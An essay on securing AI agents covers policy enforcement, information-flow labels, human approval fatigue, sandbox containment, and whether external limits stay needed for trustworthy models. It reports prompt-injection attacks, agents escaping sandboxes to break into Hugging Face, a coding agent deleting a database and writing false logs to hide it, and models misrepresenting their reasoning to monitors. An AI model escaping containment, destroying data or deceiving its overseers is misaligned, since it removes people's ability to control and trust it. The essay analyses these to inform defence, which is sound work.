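*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "do not share sensitive data" as an example of a rule that formal policy languages can't express. Whether data is sensitive depends on who receives it and why. A home address is private in most emails, for example, but a courier needs it. A formal policy can list which recipients may see which data, but someone has to decide what goes on the list.

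Enforcement is also easier in older systems because they have a fixed set of possible actions, such as the calls a program can make to its operating system. An agent can combine tools as it goes and open any web address, so nobody can write a rule for each action in advance.

The task also changes as the agent works. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for permissions once, when the user installs it. But a user who tells an assistant to pay Acme may not know that Acme now uses an online portal that requires a tax form first. A policy based on the original request would block the portal. If an invoice's mention of the portal were enough to widen the policy, though, a stranger could expand the assistant's permissions by sending an invoice. Someone can settle such cases by hand, but this takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing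 "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

### The semantic gap

Even a clear rule can be hard to enforce if the component that checks actions represents them in different terms from the rule. This mismatch is called the semantic gap. An operating system can control which files a browser writes, but it has no information about which website should receive which cookie, so the browser does that check itself. Agents lack this kind of intermediate layer. They turn a user's sentence directly into tool calls, and the checking component receives only the calls.

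In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The policy allows the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

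Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 attempted violations. Using it to block one agent's actions reduced the share of harmful effects that went through from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. Giving a check more of this history can therefore narrow the gap in enforcement, but this monitor still missed about one violation in nine.

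### When a model writes the policy

A language model can interpret an instruction like "summary totals only" and translate it into formal rules, but the gateway would enforce any mistakes in those rules too. If a malicious email caused the model to add the thief's account to the approved list, the gateway would pay the thief. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that this approach puts a model back into the trusted computing base. There is also no precise specification to check that model against.

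In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rule for each category could apply. This is an easier job than writing the rules. If the user had banned a category, the model's mistakes would have let through 14 percent of the tools that belonged in it and blocked 4 percent of those that didn't. With uncertain cases referred to the user, 11 percent would still have got through, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

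Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary tools is probably lower. But nobody in this test tried to mislead the model, and a malicious tool could come with a false description.

Ideally, the formal policy would allow exactly what the user's words allow in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous and use terms the user never defined. *SafeFlow* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. The model can point out passages relevant to whether some data should be released, but fixed rules make the decision, and the model's explanation can't authorise a release by itself. The model could still miss a passage that should have blocked a release.

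### Label explosion

In label-based enforcement, a model's output carries the labels of everything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this rule as sound but possibly too conservative.

In *APPA* (2026), a label has a set R of permitted readers and a trust level t. Combining data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′) gives the label (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), so only people who may read both inputs may read the result, which gets the lower of the two trust levels.

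Suppose the payment assistant reads the bank balance, which only the user and the accountant may see, and then an email from Acme, which only the user and Acme may see. Only the user may see both, so the assistant can no longer write to Acme or the accountant, even to say "Thank you for your email." It also can't take any action that requires trusted data, because the email was untrusted. Reading more data can't lift these restrictions, because the assistant may only write to people allowed to see everything it has read, and its trust level is that of the least trusted item. This build-up of restrictions is called label explosion.

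*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that the labels in FIDES, a labelling system for agents, were too broad in some places and too narrow in others. FIDES raised 94 false alarms in 140 scenarios where nothing carried over from the source to the output, and it missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had its effect through the agent's decisions. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, raised one false alarm and missed three cases in the same scenarios, but it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where several sources overlapped in topic.

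Another remedy is to identify which inputs affected an answer and have the model rewrite it using only those inputs. The new answer then needs only their labels. For example, the assistant could thank Acme without the bank balance in its context, and Acme would again be allowed to read the message. However, the choice of which inputs to keep may depend on all of them, so it could reveal something about the ones left out.

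*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests labels that record how much each input influenced an output. The owner would then have to decide how much influence a stranger's email may have on a payment.

### Exceptions to the labels

Because strict labels block legitimate work, most systems need controlled exceptions. Declassification releases selected secret information, while endorsement lifts an untrusted label.

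A declassification rule might let the assistant tell the accountant the total of any group of invoices, but never an individual amount. If the assistant says that the total for March is $41,200 and the total without Acme is $39,960, the accountant can work out that Acme's invoice was for $1,240. Each answer follows the rule, but together they reveal an amount the rule was meant to protect. A safe rule would also have to take account of earlier answers.

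An attacker who can influence when endorsement happens can exploit it. Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents partly prevents this. Endorsement can't remove a secrecy label, and an endorsed value stays untrusted if untrusted data influenced whether the program reached the endorsement. A thief therefore can't write an email that gets itself endorsed, though forged bills remain a problem.

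Digital signatures can help justify an exception, since they show whose key signed a bill. But a signed bill could still be wrong, and a thief who took over Acme's systems could sign a false one.

### Harms within granted permissions

Some harms involve no action that a policy could sensibly forbid. Suppose a user asks whether to sign a two-year contract with Acme, and the assistant misreads the cancellation clause and recommends signing. It has only displayed text to the person who asked for it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* leaves inaccurate or manipulated output for the user to handle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't try to eliminate made-up facts, flattery or deception either.

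A sandbox also won't catch subtly wrong code. A coding agent might write a function that pays an invoice twice when the bank is slow to respond. Every edit is in a folder the agent is allowed to change, and the harm comes later, when somebody runs the code with permissions the agent never had. NVIDIA's guidance requires developers to stop agents from writing configuration files, partly because other software often acts on those files outside the sandbox. But applying the same rule to all source code would stop a coding agent from doing its job. Tests and human reviewers may catch errors like the double payment.

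Agents can also misuse powers they legitimately hold. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how hidden instructions led Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the transfer because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose credentials each request carried.

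More precise permissions can solve problems like these once someone has noticed them, but they help less when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes disastrous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop many processes and delete running jobs, which would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. An engineer might need to do the same in an emergency. A second model, which reviews the agent's actions, flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose the example to promote that reviewer, but it shows a model's judgement catching something that the agent's permissions apparently allowed.

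### Approval fatigue

Many systems ask a person to decide cases that rules can't settle, as the payment gateway does with payments above $10,000. This works only if the person considers each request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are presumably safe.

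Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Two smaller studies had better results. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, using one of four interfaces. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

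| Source | Reviewers | What they judged | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command among routine ones | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | Ordinary prompts, half of them for unsafe actions | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 | Every action, 7 of 18 beyond the task | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | The same requests as above, with the fullest explanation | 24.2% |

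People did worst when bad requests were rare, as they usually are in real work. But the studies differ in other ways, and a lounge pass is much less serious than a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The company published the result to support replacing human approval with its own product.

Better explanations seem to help reviewers, but they also slow them down. The best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as with ordinary prompts, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At that speed, reviewing a hundred requests a day would take 55 minutes. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The study was too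 small to establish that summarising the information worked better than listing it in order.

Setting standing rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Yan let 35 of the participants set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. In total, 60 percent of out-of-task actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent for people who had to approve every action.

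Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the user's files. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit.

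The main commercial alternative is a model that reviews each action. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment and did as well late in a session as early on. It is clearly better than a tired person, but using it means relying on a model again. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users often have to choose between constant prompts and a model reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though its own experiment gives little reason to expect them to catch a bad one.

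### Can enforcement hold a capable model?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face during tests with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to the news agency Anadolu (Avcioglu, 2026).

The incident strengthened an old objection. Olson points out in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* that a sandbox is software, so it has bugs, and models are getting better at finding bugs. As models improve, adding more layers helps less. If a model has a 1 percent chance of getting through each of three independent layers, it gets through all three about once in a million runs. At 50 percent per layer, it gets through all three about once in eight runs. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10 percent in the first case and practically 100 percent in the second.

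*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) describes someone else's test of containment with GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer in software, can't contain a modern model with strong hacking skills because the machine has too many features in which the model might find a flaw.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI applied known principles poorly, so the July incident doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance agrees. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, he describes a sandbox with a hole in it and a system that nobody seemed to be monitoring. Stronger designs are also possible. James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026),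 leads a group that has proposed new software and hardware to make escapes harder.

Others think enforcement can't be relied on against a capable model that works against it, so the model's dispositions will matter more as capability grows. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee says the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but can't patch everything a creative AI might do. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better infrastructure won't be enough and that developers must change how they train models. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in has moved in this direction. The company first treated it mainly as a security issue, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the break-in to models using misaligned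 strategies to solve hard tasks.

Both explanations of the July incident may be right, since the agents needed both a gap in the environment and a willingness to use it. But "the engineers did it badly" is too easy as a general defence of enforcement, because every escape reveals some flaw the engineers could have fixed. The claim can be tested only if people state beforehand which systems will prevent escapes. Relying on dispositions is also difficult, because nobody can yet verify them well, and Mowshowitz concedes that nobody knows how to fix the training.

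The objection is also stronger against some kinds of enforcement than others. An operating system or virtual machine has millions of lines of code and almost certainly contains undiscovered flaws. A payment gateway that accepts only a payee, an account number and an amount could be small enough to have no flaws for even a highly skilled model to find. But if the assistant can attack the computer the gateway runs on, the gateway's small size offers little protection. Keeping the gateway and the bank credentials on a separate machine makes such an attack harder.

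The implementation view would gain support if systems that outside experts approved in advance kept containing newer models, even when testers told those models to break out and gave them plenty of time, and if the number of new flaws found in each system fell towards zero. The view that dispositions matter more would gain support if each generation of models broke out of the best systems built for the previous one, especially through unanticipated kinds of flaw, or if training affected the rate of escapes more than the strength of the environment did.

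An experiment could compare the effects of training and environment by testing models of similar skill but different training in both weak and strong environments. Anthropic's sandbox tests cover only weak environments, in which the newest models misused what they found outside the sandbox much less often than older models did. Those tests can't show whether a strong environment would have contained the older models anyway.

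The evidence on stronger environments is mixed. The virtual machine test counts against standard products, at least when the model is skilled at hacking. But Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, while a filter it built itself failed. That supports the implementation view, although the failure involved an outside attacker, not a model trying to escape for its own purposes.

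Events since July haven't settled the question. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent making unauthorised contact with an outside system. OpenAI may not have closed all the known gaps by then, or closing them may not have been enough. Outsiders could more easily judge which is true if OpenAI published a description of its test environment. Mickens understands why a company might not want to, but he thinks a system's problems are more likely to be found if more people look at it.

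## Would external enforcement still be needed if models became trustworthy?

Suppose training succeeds, and the payment assistant's model pursues its user's goals, reads every invoice carefully and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. The owner might then ask why the payment gateway should keep refusing the assistant's requests. Some arguments for the gateway depend on doubt about the model and would disappear if everyone knew for certain that it was this good, but others would still apply.

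### Trust that other people can't check

The bank that moves the owner's money also relies on the assistant, as does any company that insures the owner against fraud. The developer may have good private evidence about the model, from its training data and millions of transcripts, but the bank has only a published test report from a company that wants to sell the model. The bank can't tell an excellent model from one that merely passed the same tests, so it has to treat both the same way.

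In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) compares a model that only appears aligned to a clever criminal who passes a psychological evaluation. Cheng also claims that alignment becomes less reliable as models get stronger. Resistance to manipulation hasn't followed that pattern, since Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and much harder to manipulate. But better test scores can't show whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Researchers in AI control therefore design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned.

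If the bank could verify the model for itself, this argument would no longer apply to that model, but it might apply again within months, because owners replace and modify their models. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's advice to NIST, warns that updates can change a model's behaviour and recommends testing again after each one. Further training by a customer can also make a model less safe. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which about ten harmless training examples weakened a model's safety training by more than 30 percent. A firm that trained the assistant on its own invoices might therefore make it less cautious.

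Many products also combine several models, so proof that one of them is trustworthy would not cover every answer a customer receives. For example, Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 in which a safety filter hands some conversations to the older Opus 4.8. The combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, though Anthropic believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 can do less.

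Assurance about the gateway can also become outdated, for instance when someone gives the assistant a new tool that bypasses the gateway. But the owner controls when that happens, whereas the company that hosts a model can change the model without the owner doing anything.

### Copies that fail together

If 1,000 firms each employ one clerk to pay invoices, and each clerk has a 1 percent chance of being a thief, about ten firms will have a thief. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, the expected number of affected firms is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are affected and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

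An insurer can plan for ten thieves a year much more easily than for a rare year in which every client loses money at once. A limit on each assistant makes that year survivable. If the gateway lets each assistant spend at most $20,000 a day without approval, all 1,000 together can lose no more than $20 million a day through unapproved spending. Using several unrelated models would also spread the risk. But if everyone knew the chance of a flaw was zero, shared weights would be no reason for a limit.

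### The signing-key experiment

Enforcement can sometimes remove the need to know how trustworthy the model is. A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder sign software or documents so that others accept them as genuine. AI agents increasingly sign on people's behalf. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, moved the key into a keystore, a device that produces signatures but never releases the key. They ran attacks on a software imitation of the device and checked separately that the system worked with a real chip.

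A keystore stops an agent from giving the key away, but a misled agent can still ask for a signature on the wrong document. So before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written, the operator records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the document that needs signing. When the agent asks for a signature, ordinary software hashes the submitted document and refuses to sign it if the two hashes don't match.

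Sambrook and Sovio ran 48 attacks on each of three models. These are the numbers that succeeded without the protection:

| Model | All attacks | Signing the wrong document | Signing an extra document first | Revealing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 48 (14.6%) | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

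None of the 144 attacks succeeded with the protection in place. That count alone only puts the success rate below about 2.6 percent. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the software refuses every document with the wrong fingerprint and there is no key file for the agent to reveal. The figures without protection probably overstate the danger in ordinary products, since the researchers told the models to follow all instructions.

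An operator would have had trouble choosing a model from the overall rates alone, because Qwen never gave up the key but often signed the wrong document, while DeepSeek did roughly the opposite. A model's name didn't reliably predict its behavior either. In an earlier run through a different hosting service, gpt-oss-120b gave in to 21.7 percent of attacks, and a different kind of attack worked best.

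A fourth model, Minimax-M27, resisted 47 of 48 attacks with no protection. Sambrook and Sovio accept that training this strong can substitute for enforcement. They still call it an unreliable defence because it varies between versions, further training can remove it, and the operator doesn't control it. The sample is also small, and one successful attack in 48 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4 to 11 percent.

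The fingerprint works only if the operator knows in advance what the agent should sign. If the request is "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing", the system asks a person instead. The success rates of attacks on two models here fell from 87 and 100 percent to zero, but only because nobody answered the requests for approval and the system treated silence as a refusal. A busy person might have approved some of those requests.

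The system also uses another model to judge whether a request fits what the operator asked for. When this model was the only defence, it blocked every attempt to substitute a document whose name was unrelated to the expected one, but it blocked no attempts in the 60 trials where the names were similar.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments, by fixing the recipient and the amount before the agent reads an invoice. This would suit an owner who already knew from an order that Acme was owed $1,240, but an owner who wants the assistant to find out the amount owed can't fix it in advance.

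### Facts that aren't in the weights

Suppose a model is trustworthy and everyone who relies on it has proof. If an employee asks the company's assistant what a colleague earns, the right response still depends on whether the employee works in payroll. Training can't supply that fact, because the employee may have changed jobs yesterday.

Many actions that look suspicious can have innocent explanations. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 attack tasks in two benchmarks and found a plausible innocent reason for each. Someone who moves $30,000 in amounts below $10,000 might be hiding something, or might be a home buyer moving a down payment under a daily transfer limit. One of the researchers wrote all the explanations, so others might find a few of them strained, but the argument requires only some of them to be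 plausible.

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's security depends on four questions at every step: who gave the command, whether that person may set this goal, whether the action serves the goal, and whether information is crossing a boundary it shouldn't. The agent can't tell who gave a command from its wording, since a forged email can match a genuine one.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that even a perfectly aligned model would follow helpful-sounding instructions whatever their source. This seems too strong, since a good model that wasn't sure who was asking could ask for proof. But it would need proof that a stranger couldn't forge, and only something outside the model, such as the company's login system, can provide that.

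So a perfect model would still need an outside source of facts about identity and permission, but it wouldn't necessarily need an outside system to make the decision. If the login system reliably reported that the employee worked in payroll, a perfect model could decide for itself whether to answer. In practice, when the login system shows that an employee may not see salaries, the simplest approach is never to fetch them. The employee loses no access this way, because a good model would have refused anyway.

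Memory creates a similar need. Siu and colleagues describe a legal research agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a case in which a witness's identity is sealed. On Friday, it mentions the witness's name to a lawyer from another team while answering an unrelated question. A model with perfect motives could easily do this if its memory held the name with no note about the seal. Labels on stored information, or separate memories for separate cases, would prevent it.

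### Records for auditors and courts

After a disputed payment, a court may want to know who requested it, which model handled the request and what data the model used. The Next Web argues that "we used an aligned model" is no answer to a regulator, and that a developer's safety report can't show which employee sent which data to the model on a given day. The EU's AI Act places some duties on companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them, so a customer can't leave all of them to the developer.

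An untrustworthy agent shouldn't write its own records. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a database while changes were supposed to be on hold, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. They propose a log in which each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest hash.

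Ng and colleagues also want software to require evidence, such as a fresh run of a program's tests, before it marks an agent's task as finished. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined documented such a requirement.

If a model were known to be perfectly honest, a court could believe its account of what it did. The court would still need the login records, and the other side in a lawsuit might reasonably prefer evidence that didn't come from its opponent's assistant. These are reasons to record a perfect model's actions, but not to block any of them. Recording and blocking go together mainly for practical reasons. A complete record requires every action to pass through one place, and a component there can also refuse actions with little extra work. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) similarly notes that its authorisation system also serves as a record of what an agent was allowed and required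 to do.

### Why two people sign

Institutions restrict even people they have no reason to suspect. Cheng observes that societies rely less on individual conscience as the possible damage grows. They mostly punish theft after it happens, but they require people to get a licence before driving. For nuclear weapons, they don't rely only on educating the soldiers who guard them, but also use physical barriers and require more than one person to authorise the weapons' use.

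Institutions have these rules mostly because they can't tell which of their members are honest, and because honest people make mistakes or give in to threats. If two managers were known to be infallible, a second signature would add no protection against fraud or error.

But sometimes a second signature means that a second person has agreed. Suppose two partners in a firm have promised each other that neither will spend more than $50,000 alone. Even if a perfect assistant correctly predicted that the absent partner would approve a purchase, that partner wouldn't have approved it yet and could rightly object to the payment. A trustworthy assistant would wait for the approval, so a limit in the gateway would only enforce what the assistant would do anyway. The partners might still want the limit because it lets each of them see that the promise is being kept.

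If a model were perfect and verified, the remaining reasons to use outside components would mostly be to establish who may do what, keep records and obtain consent. A daily spending cap or a second check for errors would be unnecessary, because the reason for both is doubt about the model.

### What the limits cost

People who want to rely more on models point out that limits make agents less useful. CaMeL and CapLite, two of the strictest systems for enforcing rules on agents, roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. But the loss varies a great deal with the job. In the signing-key experiment, the models completed all 20 ordinary tasks they attempted, and checking the fingerprint and signing took less than half a second. Li and Zhao report that training against attacks can also make agents less useful, causing them to fail at tasks with many steps before any attacker appears.

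Rigid rules also block good judgement. If Acme really does change banks, a perfect model could confirm the change by phone and pay on time, but the gateway would delay the payment and the owner might owe a late fee. If the model never made mistakes, every such refusal would do harm with no benefit.

Cheng's paper offers a general reason to expect this, although its own conclusion favours limits. It argues that if people could write down everything a language model does as readable rules, the result would be an expert system, a kind of rule-based program built in the 1980s. Language models are far better than those programs, so their most valuable abilities must be ones that nobody can write as rules. The proof has a gap, because a complete set of rules for a modern model might be much better than those written in the 1980s. Still, nobody has written such a set, and a gateway that tried to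 replace the model's judgement with rules would probably do badly, whereas checking only the account number is much easier.

Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on how often the model makes errors. Suppose it costs $5 of staff time to check a payment above $10,000, a wrong payment of that size loses $18,000 on average, and the check catches half of them. The check pays for itself if more than one such payment in 1,800 is wrong. If the model made only one error in a million, the check would waste money. But the owner has to know the error rate, and showing that it is below one in 1,800 would take about 5,400 large payments without an error, by the 3/n bound. At 20 large payments a month, that would take more than 22 years.

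AWS recommends removing such checks gradually, one type of action at a time, as the agent builds a record of good decisions, and restoring them if that record gets worse. It expects a few fixed limits to stay for the foreseeable future, and says this is because of the consequences of certain actions, not because the agent has failed to earn trust. These limits still depend on some doubt about the agent, but a tiny amount is enough to justify them. If a mistake would cost $10 billion, a one in a million chance of making it is an expected loss of $10,000. AWS also suggests that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of the fixed rules, if experience shows that they do better.

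Spending on enforcement might also take money and talent away from alignment, though published research gives little sign of this so far. Ng and colleagues classified the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2023 to 2025, and estimated that there were 8 to 12 times as many papers on alignment during training as on safeguards around deployed models. Titles are a rough guide, and security researchers often publish enforcement work at other conferences. The count also doesn't cover what companies spend on their products.

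More worryingly, good safeguards might make developers more willing to go ahead with a model whose trustworthiness is in doubt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI, by contrast, was slowing the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks. Anthropic may well have been right, but its argument made more depend on the safeguards.

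### How a model and a guard combine

Good training and external limits guard against partly different failures. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which means preventing actions the policy forbids, from overall safety, which also includes preventing harm from permitted actions. For example, a careful model might notice that Acme's bill is $8,000 too high, which the gateway can't detect.

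When a model and an external guard cover the same failure, the benefit of having both depends on how often they fail together. Suppose 2 percent of attacks succeed against the model and the guard misses 5 percent of attacks. If the two fail independently, the guard misses 5 percent of the attacks that succeed against the model, so 0.1 percent of all attacks get through. If the guard instead misses half of the attacks that succeed against the model, 1 percent get through. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and 63 percent in the second.

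So the useful measure of a guard is how often it misses attacks that have already fooled the model, since its miss rate on attacks in general can be misleading. Anthropic's coding tests show how much the miss rate on attacks that fool the model can vary. Some Anthropic products use prompt injection probes, which check what a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it. With the probes, the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 fell by about two thirds, from 0.56 to 0.18 percent, while the share for Mythos 5 fell only from 0.45 to 0.41 percent. Most of the attacks that worked on Mythos 5 apparently got past the probes too, though the difference between the models is based on a few dozen successful attacks.

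A payment gateway is less likely to fail when the model does, because it never reads the email. But a dishonest supplier who is already on the approved list needs to fool only the model, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for cases like that.

### Opus 5 in the browser

The browser tests of Opus 5 show how a model and safeguards can work together. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Against the model alone, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, and these were spread across 11 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attempt succeeded.

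If we count each scenario as one trial, because attempts within a scenario are alike, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 2.3 percent of scenarios. A failure rate under that limit could still allow many successful attacks on a product with millions of users, and the bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

Results for the other models are better evidence about the safeguards, because those models failed more often and so left more attacks for the safeguards to stop. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own, and one succeeded with auto mode on. For Mythos 5, the number fell from about 383 to zero. If the safeguards missed the same share of attacks that fool Opus 5 as of those that fooled Opus 4.8, about one attempt in 11,000 against Opus 5 would succeed.

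However, the attacks that fool Opus 5 may be subtler and therefore harder for the safeguards to catch. Eleven scenarios are too few to tell. Even if the safeguards failed in 24 percent of the scenarios where Opus 5 fails, they would have a one in 20 chance of stopping the attacks in all 11.

Anthropic says the two safeguards fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Acting at different points helps, but it doesn't make their failures statistically independent, since a request that looks like ordinary work might pass both. The probes and the classifier also learned what to block from examples, so they don't provide the guarantee that a fixed rule about account numbers does. Bhattarai and Vu exclude learned filters from their guarantee for this reason. The zero is therefore strong evidence for using several layers, but weaker evidence that enforcement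 will hold whatever the attacker writes.

### What companies do now

Current advice to businesses is to enforce limits on AI agents outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published guidance in September 2026 that includes the rule "The model is never the control." In their view, the most important safeguard for agents is to refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't specifically allow. They also advise that an agent should be unable to fetch any record its user couldn't open directly.

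Under the guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the system's confidence level, but low-impact ones can go ahead unattended when confidence is high. The guidance also recommends that no single agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post about the same guidance, adds that each agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials, so that investigators can trace who authorised an action. AWS sells tools for much of this, so it has a commercial reason to recommend these measures.

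"Never the control" is sensible advice for any rule that ordinary software can enforce, but taken literally, it leaves out the many harms that no rule covers. If an approved supplier sends an inflated bill, for example, the model's judgement may be the only thing that stops the payment.

Developers now face a harder version of this problem with their own unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the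 companies to stop training new models.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would be an external limit on who can use a model, but it wouldn't restrict what the model could do from inside the company. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.
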